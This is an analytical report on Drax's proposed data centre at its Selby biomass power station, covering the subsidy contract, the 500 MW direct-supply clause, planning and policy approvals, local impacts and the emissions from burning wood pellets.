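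| | Winter | Summer | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum output | 33% of capacity, 3.7 TWh | 11% of capacity, 1.2 TWh | 5.0 TWh |
| Most that can earn subsidy | 38% of capacity, 4.3 TWh | 16% of capacity, 1.8 TWh | 6.1 TWh |

If Drax misses a seasonal minimum, it has to pay the LCCC 35% of the reference price for each missing megawatt-hour, or £28 when the reference price is £80. Officials wanted to stop Drax from selling its pellets elsewhere when Britain needed the electricity. Above the upper limit, Drax can generate as much as it likes, but it gets only the market price.

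At a reference price of £80, the top-up on 6 TWh would cost bill payers £480m a year, and each £1 change in that price would change the cost by £6m. The government expected the new contract to halve Drax's subsidy and save each household nearly £6 a year. Sean estimates the reduction at £365m a year, based on the Guardian's figure of about £2m a day for current support.

Drax expects the station's adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) to average £100m to £200m a year under the contract. Spread over 6 TWh a year, that is about £17 to £33 per MWh. Drax kept this target when the strike price fell before signing because it expected its fuel costs to fall too.

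If the station earns much more than expected, Drax has to share the profit with the LCCC, which takes 30% of any profit between £160m and £210m a year and 60% of anything above that. In Pocklington's examples, Drax would pay £12m on a profit of £200m and £69m on a profit of £300m. The final payment depends on profits over the whole four years, so one very good winter would not necessarily trigger a payment. Argus Media describes the shared profit as revenue minus allowable running costs and capital investment, and reports that Drax's £100m to £200m target already takes the sharing into account.

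### Asking for 500 MW

Drax did not mention a data centre when it announced the signed contract. Majid later reported in *Drax to open first data centre and scale back pellet production* that the company could request up to 500 MW for a data centre during the contract period.

According to Stan, the government and the LCCC would weigh value for consumers, energy security and sustainability. Officials would presumably want to know what the data centre was paying, whether the station could still cover winter peaks, and where the extra wood would come from. Stan mentions no deadline for a decision or minimum standard that would entitle Drax to approval, so ministers seem to have a lot of discretion.

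Drax can already sell unlimited unsubsidised power to the grid, where anyone in the country can use it. It needs permission for a private cable because the cable would reserve for one customer part of the 2.6 GW that consumers are paying to keep available.

The minimum output rules may explain the 500 MW figure. Each unit has to average at least 22% of its capacity over the winter, which is 142 MW for a 645 MW unit. If one unit ran at full power all winter and sent 500 MW to the data centre, it would have 145 MW left for the grid, just enough to meet the minimum, assuming the data centre's share doesn't count towards it. This could easily be a coincidence, and Drax would probably spread the load across several units.

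On 5 November 2026, Nexithon Technologies listed an amendment to the CfD among the things the project still lacked. Drax has little reason to hurry, since Phase 1 would run on grid power. Sean, citing the Guardian, writes that Drax hopes to get the approvals for direct supply before 2031.

Drax would presumably need the LCCC's consent only until the contract ends in March 2031. If Phase 2 were delayed until that summer, Drax could supply it without using the clause, unless the company had signed another subsidy contract by then. So ministers have the most influence over a data centre that opens early, in 2028 or 2029.

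Drax would also need more fuel. In September 2026 it said it had contracted nearly all the fuel it needed from outside suppliers for the four years of the CfD. It did not say whether that fuel would cover a data centre as well as the subsidised 6 TWh.

### Would households subsidise the data centre?

Bill payers should not have to pay a top-up on the data centre's electricity. Drax can earn subsidy on only about 6 TWh a year and will want to use that allowance on power for the grid. Supplying the data centre with a steady 500 MW would take another 4.4 TWh a year, nearly all of it above the limit. However, the published accounts of the 500 MW clause do not explicitly rule out a top-up on the data centre's share. Ministers would need to make sure Drax could not sell power privately at £135 per MWh and then collect another £80 per MWh from bill payers.

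An indirect subsidy is harder to rule out, because Drax could charge the data centre little more than the cost of fuel and leave consumers to pay for the station's upkeep.

They could get some of this back through the profit-sharing rules, if data centre sales count as part of the station's profit. Suppose the station makes £150m a year without a data centre. Selling 4.4 TWh at £135 per MWh, with fuel costing £95, would add £175m and bring the total to £325m. If this happened in all four years, the LCCC would receive £84m a year, nearly half of the extra profit, but it would receive nothing if the sales did not count.

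Consumers would do worse if Phase 2 ran only in the last year of the contract, because the profit would be averaged with three ordinary years. The LCCC would then get about £40m in total. At a price of £95, there would be no extra profit to share.

Consumers would have to weigh any gain against the cost of replacing the 500 MW in winter, which is fairly small, and the network and policy charges that the data centre would avoid, which could be much larger. They might also lose part of the benefit Drax promised them. In a factsheet about the contract, Drax (2025) attributed part of Baringa's estimated saving to lower wholesale prices from using less gas and importing less electricity. If a new data centre takes 500 MW of Drax's output on a cold evening, gas plants or imports will have to supply more of everyone else's power.

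Consumers could still gain overall if the data centre paid a fair share of the fixed costs and cut its demand during shortages. Ministers can insist on both, because the contract gives Drax no automatic right to their consent.

### What happens to the station after March 2031?

Without a subsidy or a data centre, Drax would have to sell its power at market prices, which are usually lower than its fuel cost. Even after a rise over the summer, the power Drax had sold for 2027 averaged only £85 per MWh as of mid-September 2026.

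Drax can do much better for short periods. Between the end of July and mid-September, which included a heatwave, it added a net 0.3 TWh of sales at an average of almost £176 per MWh. Wood power is very profitable at that price. But the strike price implies that the station needs about £390m a year (£65 per MWh on 6 TWh) on top of its fuel bill to cover fixed costs and a return. To earn that from peak prices alone, Drax would have to sell nearly 5 TWh a year at £176 per MWh, and prices are rarely that high for long.

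Payments for being available in winter would help a little. In March 2026, Drax's hydro plants provisionally won contracts for these payments in 2029–30, at £27 per kilowatt. At that price, the biomass units would earn about £60m a year from them.

A data centre paying £135 per MWh would contribute £175m a year at 500 MW and £350m at 1 GW. Phase 2 would therefore cover less than half of what the station needs, while the full site would cover most of it. This helps explain why Gardiner relied on Phases 2 and 3 together when he talked about another fifty years for the station.

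The rest of the company is less dependent on the outcome. *Drax backs outlook, continues to mull options for power station site* (Cutler, 2026) reports that Drax earned £947m of adjusted EBITDA in 2025. *Drax broadens energy generation portfolio as demand expected to soar* (Rahman, 2026) reported on 23 November that the company was aiming for £800m to £900m in 2029 and more than £1bn in 2031. If the power station earns £100m to £200m in 2029, it will provide between an eighth and a quarter of the total.

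Drax has been spending heavily on other kinds of power. In July 2026 it paid £561m for Bluefield Solar Income Fund, which owns 0.9 GW of solar and wind farms, and it is also investing in batteries and gas turbines. The 2029 target covers only existing assets and committed investments, so it cannot depend on the data centre, which nobody has yet decided to build. Drax could probably survive the closure of the wood-burning units, but most of the jobs at Selby might be lost.

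### From an option to a partnership

Drax first raised the idea of a data centre in November 2024. Its main long-term plan for the station was then bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which would capture the carbon dioxide from burning wood and store it underground. In *Government support for low-carbon dispatchable generation from 2027*, which explained the outline subsidy deal, Drax said a data centre "could be complementary" to BECCS.

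Drax held talks with data centre operators during 2025. By November it had made the project part of York and North Yorkshire's bid to become an AI Growth Zone, but the government rejected the bid. In December Drax published a plan for 100 MW by 2027. A spokesperson said further details had yet to be finalised, according to Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station*, and Drax had not applied for planning permission.

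Bioenergy News' *Drax posts record renewable generation as it eyes data centre and storage* repeated the 2027 date in early 2026, along with a possible final size of 1.2 GW. Drax gave no opening date for the first phase in its April and September trading updates, and in November it moved the target to early 2028. The delay might be only a few months, but Drax had spent almost a year on the planning application without submitting it.

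Drax also now seems to favour the data centre over BECCS as its plan for when the subsidy ends. It does not mention carbon capture on its November 2026 web page about the project, where it says a data centre would give the site a "long-term route" to supporting the regional economy. One attraction is that a data centre would bring in private money, whereas BECCS would need another government contract.

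Drax has some experience of supplying data centres, though on a much smaller scale and without using the Selby station. From January 2027 it will supply the data centre company Global Switch with 55 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of solar power a year for ten years. Drax will act as the intermediary between the solar generator and the customer, an arrangement known as sleeving. The deal covers about 30% of Global Switch's British electricity use, or more than 70% when combined with an earlier deal that Drax supported, according to Drax Energy Solutions in *Global Switch secures long-term renewable electricity agreement with support from Drax*.

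A supply of 55 GWh a year averages just over 6 MW. Phase 2 would need about eighty times as much, supplied by Drax's own boilers. But the Global Switch deal shows that a data centre company will sign a ten-year electricity contract, twice as long as the leases Radiant wants from its customers.

### What investors made of it

Drax's shares rose almost 9% in a falling market on the day of the announcement, adding roughly £240m to the company's value, which reached nearly £3bn. Nexithon Technologies reported that JPMorgan analysts thought the news could raise expectations that the station would keep running after its subsidy expires.

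That reading is plausible, because Phase 1 could hardly justify the whole rise. Drax would probably receive rent and fees from a 100 MW data centre, but other companies would provide most of the capital and expect most of the return.

If Phases 2 and 3 let the station earn £150m a year for fifteen years from 2031, those earnings would be worth about £750m in November 2026 at a 10% discount rate, before tax and any new investment. A £240m rise would then mean that investors thought this outcome about 30 percentage points more likely than the day before. These inputs are guesses, and higher earnings or a longer life would make the implied change in likelihood smaller.

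The rise only brought the shares back to about where they had been in the spring. It took them to 877p that morning, according to Hunt, while Cutler gives a price of 882.8p on 30 April, six months before Drax named a partner.

Nexithon Technologies writes that the market had valued Drax mostly on its biomass subsidy. That seems overstated for the years ahead, because Drax expects much of its future earnings to come from other sources.

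### Does the data centre undo the government's limit?

Ministers agreed to the new subsidy on the understanding that the station would run much less. Pocklington told MPs that the limits would move it "from providing baseload power to dispatchable capacity". A data centre needs baseload power, a steady supply day and night. With a 500 MW customer, the station would run at 46% of its capacity over the year instead of 27%.

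Opponents of wood burning can reasonably object that Drax would be using a private customer to restore many of the running hours that ministers had cut, and that the government limited its support to four years. Slaughter and May (2025), which advised Drax on the contract, calls it "transitional revenue support", which seems inconsistent with a plan to keep the station open for another fifty years.

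Drax can answer that the government limited how much power it would subsidise but left the company free to generate more. Ministers also accepted a contract that anticipates a data centre. Gardiner argues that the project would protect hundreds of jobs and "maintain a critical source of this country's energy security". If private customers paid the station's costs after 2031, the country could keep some dependable winter power without another subsidy.

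Drax is right about what the contract permits, but the critics' concern about its likely effect is reasonable. At normal market prices, Drax would lose money on most power it generated above the subsidised amount, so the limit would in practice keep the boilers off for much of the year. If a data centre paid £135 per MWh, Drax would run the boilers more and burn a lot more wood.

Ministers could reduce the conflict by asking the data centre to use grid power when wind and solar are plentiful. This might suit the data centre too, because if the wholesale price fell to £10 per MWh, grid power would cost it £65 to £95 per MWh including the usual charges, no more than Drax would pay for the pellets alone. The site would need enough import capacity, and the power contract would have to let the customer stop buying from Drax in those hours. Drax, however, has been advertising wood power around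 the clock.

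## What permissions does the project need, and how does it fit UK policy?

Phase 1 needs planning permission from either North Yorkshire Council or a government minister. Drax was still preparing its application in early November 2026. The government wants many more AI data centres but turned down a bid to make this site an AI Growth Zone. Drax now hopes for similar help under a newer policy, the Data Centre Covenant. Even with a quick planning decision, the partners are very unlikely to have 100 MW running by the end of March 2028.

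### The 6 GW target

The government estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Reaching that from today's 2 GW or so would mean building at least 4 GW in about four years, roughly half the data centre capacity in the grid connection queue that has a connection date by 2030. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) argues that the NHS and the armed forces will come to depend on AI, and that foreign computing could be hard to get in a shortage.

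Drax says its project could make "a significant contribution" to these ambitions "by 2030 and beyond". Phase 1 would supply less than 2% of the 6 GW, and Phases 1 and 2 together would supply a tenth. But Phase 2 might not be finished until 2031, and the rest of the site would come later.

Ministers can speed up the projects they favour mainly by designating a place as an AI Growth Zone or by helping an individual project under the Covenant. The Treasury published the Covenant with the Budget on 28 October 2026.

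| | AI Growth Zone | Data Centre Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| What can qualify | A place able to support data centres of more than 500 MW | A "strategic" data centre, a term ministers have yet to define |
| What the project receives | A faster grid connection, simpler planning and cheaper electricity | Help with a grid connection and planning |
| What it must offer | A convincing case on power, the environment and local benefit, judging by the refusal at Drax | Compliance with five tests |

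The government has announced five zones: two in England, two in Wales and one in Scotland. The electricity discounts start in April 2027 and depend on location. They are worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and up to £14 in north-east England.

### The bid that failed

The York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority, led by mayor David Skaith, announced its bid for an AI growth zone in June 2025. The University of York was a close partner, according to *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone* (Harrison-Broninski, 2026, Land and Climate Review). The Canary also lists North Yorkshire Council among the applicants. The applicants proposed a 1.2 GW data centre at the power station, on a campus with space for university research and training.

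The University of York said the project would be the world's first carbon-negative data centre. The claim depended on carbon capture equipment that Drax has not installed. More than 60 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked the government not to fund the scheme, and students at York campaigned against their university's part in it.

In early August 2026 Sarah Thompson, a pro-vice-chancellor at York, wrote to the students that "Drax is no longer under consideration as a site for the Growth Zone". Harrison-Broninski made the refusal public on 7 October.

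The trade publication Datacenter Dynamics then reported why the UK had rejected the bid, according to ServerNews' Russian summary, *Великобритания отклонило заявку на создание 1,2-ГВт «углеродно-отрицательного» ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Officials reportedly found that the bid lacked convincing plans for its power supply, raised environmental problems and offered no clear economic benefit to local people. The summary does not identify who gave these reasons, so they deserve some caution.

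The complaint about power may reflect two limits at Drax, even though it is the country's largest power station. Its subsidy contract lets it ask to send at most 500 MW to a data centre, less than half of what the bid needed, and it has no guaranteed income after March 2031. If officials had these limits in mind, the same doubts apply to Phases 2 and 3 of the present plan, but not to Phase 1, which would run on grid power.

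Drax replied that it had been glad to support the bid but had never relied on it alone. The refusal means the site will not get the benefits of a zone, including priority for grid connections. It does not forbid a data centre of any size at Drax, and the council can still grant planning permission. Phase 1 loses the least, because faster grid access is much of a zone's value and Drax already has most of the equipment. The later phases lose a form of government backing that might have reassured lenders.

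### How ministers chose the zones

On 27 October 2026 the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption published *Zoned Out*, a report by Kamila Kingstone and Susan Hawley on who had access to ministers while they designed the zones. EuropeanPowell (2026), who advised on the report and opposes the policy, summarises the findings in *Zoned by the Applicants*. Most of the figures, however, come from official meeting records and freedom of information responses.

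Businesses made up 79% of the organisations at ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to designate the groups' areas. No environmental group met a minister or a top official while the policy was being developed. One of the ministers' meetings, in December 2024, was with Brookfield and the cloud company Nscale. The government released heavily redacted minutes, and the legible parts do not mention local or environmental issues.

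Ministers would naturally talk mostly to the companies they wanted to build data centres, but hearing from no environmental groups is harder to defend when the policy could add several gigawatts of electricity demand. Still, access to government evidently did not guarantee success, since the Drax bid failed despite backing from a large company and a mayor.

The report's findings on investment are more relevant to Drax, whose £20bn headline figure is the same kind of estimate as the one for the North East zone. In September 2025 the government said that zone was "set to attract" up to £20bn. Officials later explained that this was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. Ten data centres there had received planning permission six months before the zone existed, and no more were planned.

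### Does the plan meet the Covenant's tests?

Drax says its plan aligns with the Covenant's criteria, Nexithon Technologies reported two days after the partnership was announced. Drax can say this despite the earlier refusal of the Growth Zone bid because the two policies have different requirements. Officials had to judge whether that bid was convincing, but a company can declare that it intends to meet the Covenant's criteria before anyone has checked.

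| Test | What Drax has offered | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the energy costs it creates and support the grid | Phase 1 would draw on the grid; Phase 2 would take power directly from the station | Probably for Phase 1, doubtful for Phase 2 |
| Agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community | A voluntary fund of unstated size | Partly |
| Use energy and water efficiently and reuse heat | Access to the station's cooling systems | Too early to tell |
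| Create jobs and apprenticeships, and use British suppliers and AI hardware | General aims for jobs and regional suppliers | Too early to tell |
| Provide secure computing for the NHS and other public services | A general claim to strengthen "sovereign AI capability" | Too early to tell |

The first test is the most awkward for Drax. HM Treasury wants data centres to cover their costs so that households "do not pick up the bill", but Phase 2 would avoid charges that other customers would then have to pay. Drax could meet the test by agreeing to contribute anyway, though that would remove much of the private cable's financial advantage.

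HM Treasury asks for a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or lower. This is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by what its computers use, so a site with 100 MW of computers could draw no more than 130 MW. A new liquid-cooled building should meet this limit. Reusing the heat would be harder, because it leaves the chips as warm water and the power station is several miles from the town of Selby. HM Treasury requires reuse only where there is "a viable local user", which might be a greenhouse.

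The project could also fall short on supporting British hardware. The most important sites are supposed to make "a meaningful contribution" to developing and using it, but most of the chips will probably come from Nvidia, an American company that backs Brookfield's AI fund.

So Drax's claim is fair as a statement of intent, at least for Phase 1, but Drax has so far shown little evidence for it. No one can yet confirm that the project qualifies, because the government has not yet defined a strategic data centre. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers think this uncertainty could complicate investment decisions.

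If Drax did qualify, Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) lists several ways a new Ministerial Control Centre under the Minister for AI could help. Ministers could reserve grid capacity for the project, including capacity that other developers had given up, or help it take over another data centre's connection contract. Either would be useful if the grid operator decided that Phase 1 needed new import rights. The government also plans to let "exceptionally strategic" projects generate power on site while they wait for a grid connection. This is meant to be temporary, so it doesn't fit Drax's plan for a permanent supply from the station.

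Critics think the government is asking for too little in return. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the Covenant "completely lacking in teeth" in an interview (Alexander, 2026). Joining is voluntary, and the Treasury set no penalty for failing a test, although a strategic project that failed would presumably lose its claim to support. A government spokesperson replied that ministers "firmly expect" data centres to use "clean, homegrown power", with few exceptions. Drax burns mostly American wood, so its power would be hard to describe as homegrown.

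### Who decides on planning permission?

The project would ordinarily need planning permission from North Yorkshire Council under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. Until January 2026, this was the only route for a data centre of any size (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2026). Developers can now ask to use the system for nationally significant infrastructure, such as large power stations, in which a minister decides after a public examination. They first need a direction under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008, which the planning consultancy Lichfields stresses "is not an entitlement". The housing and planning ministry published one such decision, on a data centre campus in Norfolk, on 4 December 2026.

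The government is still writing the national planning rules for data centres. Its consultation on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) closes on 8 January 2027, and a committee of MPs began examining the draft on 4 December. The draft would send projects with at least 100 MW of computing equipment to the national system, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026). The department says the statement applies to developers who request a direction, so meeting the threshold may allow a project to opt in rather than require it to.

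Phase 1, at "up to 100MW of compute capacity", falls exactly on that line. Drax could presumably stay below it by building 99 MW. The local route would suit Phase 1 because it is much quicker:

| Stage | Local route | National route |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Usually several months of surveys and consultation | A ministerial direction, then often a year or more of preparation |
| Decision after the developer applies | 13 weeks, or 16 with a full environmental assessment; often longer by agreement | About 16 months |
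| Time for opponents to start a court challenge | Six weeks | Six weeks |

The national route makes more sense for the later phases. A developer can use it to get consent for a data centre and its power generation together, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

If Drax applied to the local council, it would need to submit drawings, a design statement and studies of traffic, noise, flood risk, wildlife and the effect on the landscape. The council would probably require a formal environmental statement for a project this large. Opponents could then argue that the statement should cover the whole gigawatt, since Drax presents Phase 1 as the first part of a larger scheme. A wider assessment would take longer and would make the burning of wood part of the decision, which Drax would prefer to limit to the building and its grid supply.

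National policy favours Drax because councils in England must give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs). North Yorkshire Council has also recently approved the company's plans. In September 2026, its strategic planning committee let Drax remove up to 23.5 million tonnes of old coal ash from a mound beside the station, with limits on working hours (Willis (2026), in *Decades of ash to be moved from Drax*).

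The council backed a data centre at Drax as part of the Growth Zone bid and may now have to decide whether to permit one. Councillors can rule on a project they have supported in general, but they must consider the application with an open mind, and opponents could cite the earlier bid in a court challenge.

The project needs planning permission, the grid operator's approval and, for direct supply before March 2031, consent under the subsidy contract. Its backup generators would probably need an environmental permit too. Phase 1 might have about fifty diesel engines of 2.5 MW each, which together would be well above the size at which the Environment Agency regulates them as a large combustion plant.

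### Could Phase 1 open by March 2028?

Nexithon Technologies reported on 5 November that Drax expected to begin its public consultation that month. Drax's page gives no dates for it. Drax would normally have to collect responses and change its plans where necessary before applying.

Even at xAI's twelve-month pace, the partners would have to start major construction by about the end of March 2027. If the council took 16 weeks to decide, Drax would have to apply by 9 December 2026, which seems close to impossible because the consultation was due to begin only a few weeks earlier.

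In a more realistic timetable, Drax would apply in February 2027 and receive permission in June, and work would start in July. The data centre would open in July 2028 if construction took twelve months, or in the first half of 2029 if it took the more usual time of nearly two years. Both dates assume that the partners have a tenant and funding by July 2027 and that nobody goes to court. On the national route, Drax might still not have permission by March 2028.

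The partners could still open part of the data centre on time by starting with one small hall of factory-built modules, perhaps 10 or 20 MW, and calling it the start of Phase 1. Before the partnership was announced, Datacenter Dynamics reported only that the data centre could open before the end of the decade. That is a much safer expectation for the full 100 MW than the first quarter of 2028.

### How many jobs would there be?

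Data centres employ few people for their cost. Drax has not said how many would work in this one, but other developers' figures give a rough idea. Blackstone's campus at Cambois, near Blyth, is expected to have 400 permanent jobs, or about 40 in each building. In the *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction*, another developer forecast about 400 jobs at a 300 MW campus, with average pay of roughly £42,000 to £68,000.

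Phase 1 might create 40 to 80 permanent jobs if it were one or two buildings, based on the Blyth figures, or about 130 for 100 MW, based on the M40 figures. Construction would employ more people for a shorter time. The government counted three construction jobs for every permanent one in the North East zone, and the same ratio would mean between 120 and 400 construction jobs for Phase 1.

Drax's larger claims are mostly about existing jobs. The Growth Zone bid was supposed to protect 7,000 jobs, half of them in the north of England, according to the BBC's *North Yorkshire bids to become AI Growth Zone*. By November 2026, Gardiner spoke only of "hundreds" of jobs, most of which depend on the later phases.

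Published job estimates also need checking at their source. According to EuropeanPowell, the government admitted that its estimate for the North East zone came from the developer. Officials then reused the number for South Wales and scaled it down to estimate 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire.

### Water, noise and the community fund

Drax has published no water figures for the data centre. Water use depends mainly on whether the operators cool the chips by evaporating water, as the station's cooling towers do, or by pumping it round a closed loop and blowing air over radiators. Removing 100 MW of heat by evaporation would take about 3.6 million litres of water a day, roughly what 26,000 people use at home. A closed loop uses very little water once it is full, but its fans need more electricity.

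The power station takes its cooling water from the River Ouse. If the data centre did the same, it would put little pressure on the public water supply, and it would evaporate far less water than either of the closed coal units did. The company would still have to show that its permission to take river water covered the new use.

Noise could be a bigger issue for the nearest villages. The data centre's cooling fans would run day and night, and operators have to test the diesel generators regularly. The power station already makes noise, but from April 2027 it is due to run much less, especially in summer, so a steady hum would be easier to hear on quiet summer nights than it would be today. The council could set noise limits based on nights when the station is off.

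The community fund is equally undefined. For strategic projects, HM Treasury expects "substantial investment" in proportion to the development's size, on top of the payments that planning law requires. Blackstone agreed to pay £110m into a local investment fund in Northumberland, about 1% of its project's cost. At the same rate, the payment for Phase 1 would be about £27m. Residents can use that figure as a starting point, though it is generous because Blackstone's payment was part of a land deal with the council.

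### What do local people think?

Most coverage of the November announcement quoted the companies and financial analysts, not residents, councillors or Selby's MP. Residents had few details to respond to because Drax had not published a site layout, building heights or a noise study on its project page. The clearest local support came earlier, from Skaith, who called the region "shovel ready" during the Growth Zone bid.

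Organised opposition has focused on the power station. The Stop Burning Trees Coalition's petition, *Stop Drax, Stop Dirty Data Centres!*, argues that the project would give Drax a reason to keep burning wood. Merry Dickinson, a campaigner with the coalition, told Harrison-Broninski that police had "repeatedly intimidated local people who speak out about Drax". A York student also described an unusual police presence at a university event about the company. Students also objected to AI itself, which they feared would reduce the number of graduate jobs.

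The ash mound application drew only three objections from residents, who raised dust, noise, lighting and the loss of woodland. In Leeds, about twenty miles away, 45,000 people signed a petition against a data centre complex planned by Microsoft, according to *Tech firm in talks to build second data centre in Leeds* (Mort, 2026). Leeds is far bigger, and many people around Selby have worked at the power station, so the reaction at Drax may be milder.

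The consultation should give a better idea, depending on what Drax asks. When the developer Vantage ran the consultation for a Growth Zone site in Bridgend, it asked residents why they thought data centres were important to Wales.

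## What would the project mean for emissions and forests?

Phase 1 would cause roughly 110,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year if its electricity were as clean as the British average. Generating a full gigawatt from the wood-burning units would emit about 8 million tonnes a year. Britain's official accounts would record none of the 8 million tonnes, because international rules assign the carbon in wood to the country where the trees grew. The actual effect on the climate depends on how fast the forests grow back, and on what would have happened to the trees and the power station without the data centre.

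### Why the chimney counts as zero

Governments report their emissions to the United Nations under rules written by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The rules count a tree's carbon as lost when it is felled rather than when it is burned, because recording both would count the same carbon twice. When loggers cut a pine in Mississippi, the loss belongs in the American accounts under land use, and Britain records zero when Drax burns the pellets.

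The loss is hard to see in the American accounts, because governments estimate the net change in carbon across their forests. If a country's forests absorbed 100 million tonnes of CO2 in a year and felling for pellets removed 10 million, it would report a net uptake of 90 million. Emissions from the fuel used for logging and for drying the pellets are included in the producing country's energy figures. Emissions from the ships' fuel are in neither country's total, because governments report international shipping separately.

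Drax defended these rules in evidence to a committee of MPs, saying they prevent double counting while still covering the whole life of the fuel. Biofuelwatch (2026), a group that campaigns against large-scale bioenergy, replied that the IPCC itself warns against assuming that biomass is carbon neutral. Both points are correct, because the zero only determines which country reports the emissions.

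Counting emissions from burning wood as zero becomes a problem when governments use that figure to decide who pays for emissions. Under the UK Emissions Trading Scheme, power stations buy an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit from fossil fuels, but Drax needs none for its wood. Harrison-Broninski calls this a "carbon accounting loophole". In principle, the country that produces the wood could limit the damage through its own climate target, but the United States, Drax's largest supplier, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

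### How long does a forest take to catch up?

Harvesting, processing, transporting and burning a tonne of wood releases about 1.9 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a measure that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect), according to the University of Sheffield's *The Burning Question*. A tree planted at the same time would capture nearly 1.7 tonnes by the time it matured, about 35 years later. Foresters would have to plant 14% more woodland than they felled to capture the rest.

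A power station that burns wood every year adds more carbon dioxide to the air long before the forest has reabsorbed its earlier emissions. If Phase 2 emitted 4 million tonnes a year for twenty years, it would release 80 million tonnes in total. If each year's felled trees grew back at a steady rate over 35 years, the new trees would have absorbed about 23 million tonnes by the end of the twenty years. The forest would need another 35 years to absorb the remaining 57 million.

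This example assumes the trees would otherwise have stayed standing at the same size. The carbon debt is larger if they would have kept growing, and much smaller if the pellets came from sawdust or branches that would have rotted within a few years, because most of that carbon would soon have returned to the air. Published payback times vary widely for this reason. Biofuelwatch cites a range of 44 to 104 years, and even that assumes the forest grows back fully.

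Supporters of wood power prefer to assess forest carbon across a whole region. If growth in the region keeps pace with felling, its forests hold as much carbon as before. That is a reasonable test of whether a forest is shrinking, but it doesn't show that the wood is carbon neutral, because the region might have stored more carbon each year with less felling.

### What did Drax emit in 2025?

The power station emitted 14.1 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025, according to *UK’s largest emitter Drax reports record emissions in 2025* (2026) by the energy think tank Ember. Ember ranked it as Britain's largest emitter for the eleventh year running. It emitted more than four times as much as the second-largest emitter, the Pembroke gas power station. Drax burned 7.5 million tonnes of wood and generated 15.4 TWh, about 5% of Britain's electricity.

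Ember took the 14.1 million tonnes from Drax's own annual report, so the two agree on how much the power station emitted. Drax reports the emissions as "biogenic", meaning the carbon recently came from plants, and regards them as part of a natural cycle. Ember includes them in a ranking that otherwise consists mostly of fossil fuel users. Drax called the calculations in an earlier Ember ranking "flawed", according to BusinessGreen's *Drax branded UK's 'biggest carbon polluter' in latest biomass subsidy row*.

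Drax first reported 13.3 million tonnes for 2024 and later raised the figure to 13.9 million, so campaign material from different months gives different totals.

The station emitted 0.92 tonnes of CO2 per MWh in 2025. Ember gives an average of 0.94 for Drax since 2020 and 0.48 for gas, though efficient British gas stations emit closer to 0.4. Burning wood therefore emits about twice as much CO2 per MWh as burning gas, and any climate benefit has to come from the forest afterwards.

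### Phase 1: the emissions of the grid

British grid electricity has averaged about 125 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in recent years. At that rate, Phase 1 would account for about 110,000 tonnes of CO2 a year if it drew 100 MW all year, or 0.876 TWh. The grid average leaves out the CO2 from burning wood. Adding Drax's 14.1 million tonnes to the national total would raise Phase 1's share to about 150,000 tonnes.

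An average is arguably the wrong measure for a new customer, because gas power stations often generate more to meet extra demand, while wind farms do not. If gas supplied all the extra electricity, Phase 1 would cause emissions of about 350,000 tonnes a year. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* also warns that data centres could prolong the use of gas if clean power does not grow fast enough.

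Carbon Brief also reports a government estimate that 11.2 GW of AI computing would cause emissions of at most 142,000 tonnes a year by 2035. If those computers ran at that power all year, their electricity would have to emit about 1.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly a ninetieth of today's grid average. At today's average, Phase 1 alone would emit more than three-quarters of the estimated national total. The grid should be cleaner by 2035, but a fall that large looks very optimistic.

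### Checking the 8.6 million tonnes

The figure campaigners use most comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The letter-writing page on Action Network cites NRDC's analysis for its claims that the project would need 4.9 million tonnes of wood a year and release "an additional 8.6 million tonnes of carbon annually". The second figure must be for CO2, because 4.9 million tonnes of dry wood contains only about 2.5 million tonnes of carbon.

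The page gives no method, but the numbers are consistent with a 1 GW data centre running all year on 8.76 TWh of electricity from wood. The table compares them with estimates for the same site based on Drax's actual performance in 2025.

| | Wood per MWh | CO2 per MWh | Wood a year | CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC's estimate | 0.56 tonnes | 0.98 tonnes | 4.9 million tonnes | 8.6 million tonnes |
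| Drax's 2025 rates | 0.49 tonnes | 0.92 tonnes | 4.3 million tonnes | 8.0 million tonnes |

NRDC's CO2 estimate is about 7% higher than Drax's record implies, perhaps because NRDC included some supply-chain emissions or assumed a slightly larger site. Its estimate for wood is 15% higher, but almost matches the government's rate of 0.55 tonnes per MWh. NRDC was less careful in its earlier *Real Renewables Avoid Burning 32 Million Tonnes of Wood*, which assumed that generating 44 TWh would take 32 million tonnes of pellets, about 50% more per MWh than Drax used in 2025.

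The figure of 8.6 million tonnes is a fair estimate of the CO2 from burning enough wood to supply a gigawatt, but it applies to the finished site, which Drax does not expect until after 2031. Phase 2 alone would burn 2.1 to 2.4 million tonnes of pellets a year and emit about 4 million tonnes of CO2.

### Additional to what?

Until March 2031, the project's emissions can be compared with what the station would emit under its subsidy contract. Ember expects the station's emissions to fall to around 5.8 million tonnes a year from 2027, unless Drax generates extra power without subsidy. Drax would normally lose money on that power, so nearly all of Phase 2's 4 million tonnes would come on top of the 5.8 million.

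The total would then be 9.8 million tonnes, still about 30% below 2025. Drax could truthfully say that its emissions had fallen, but campaigners would also be right that the data centre had added 4 million tonnes.

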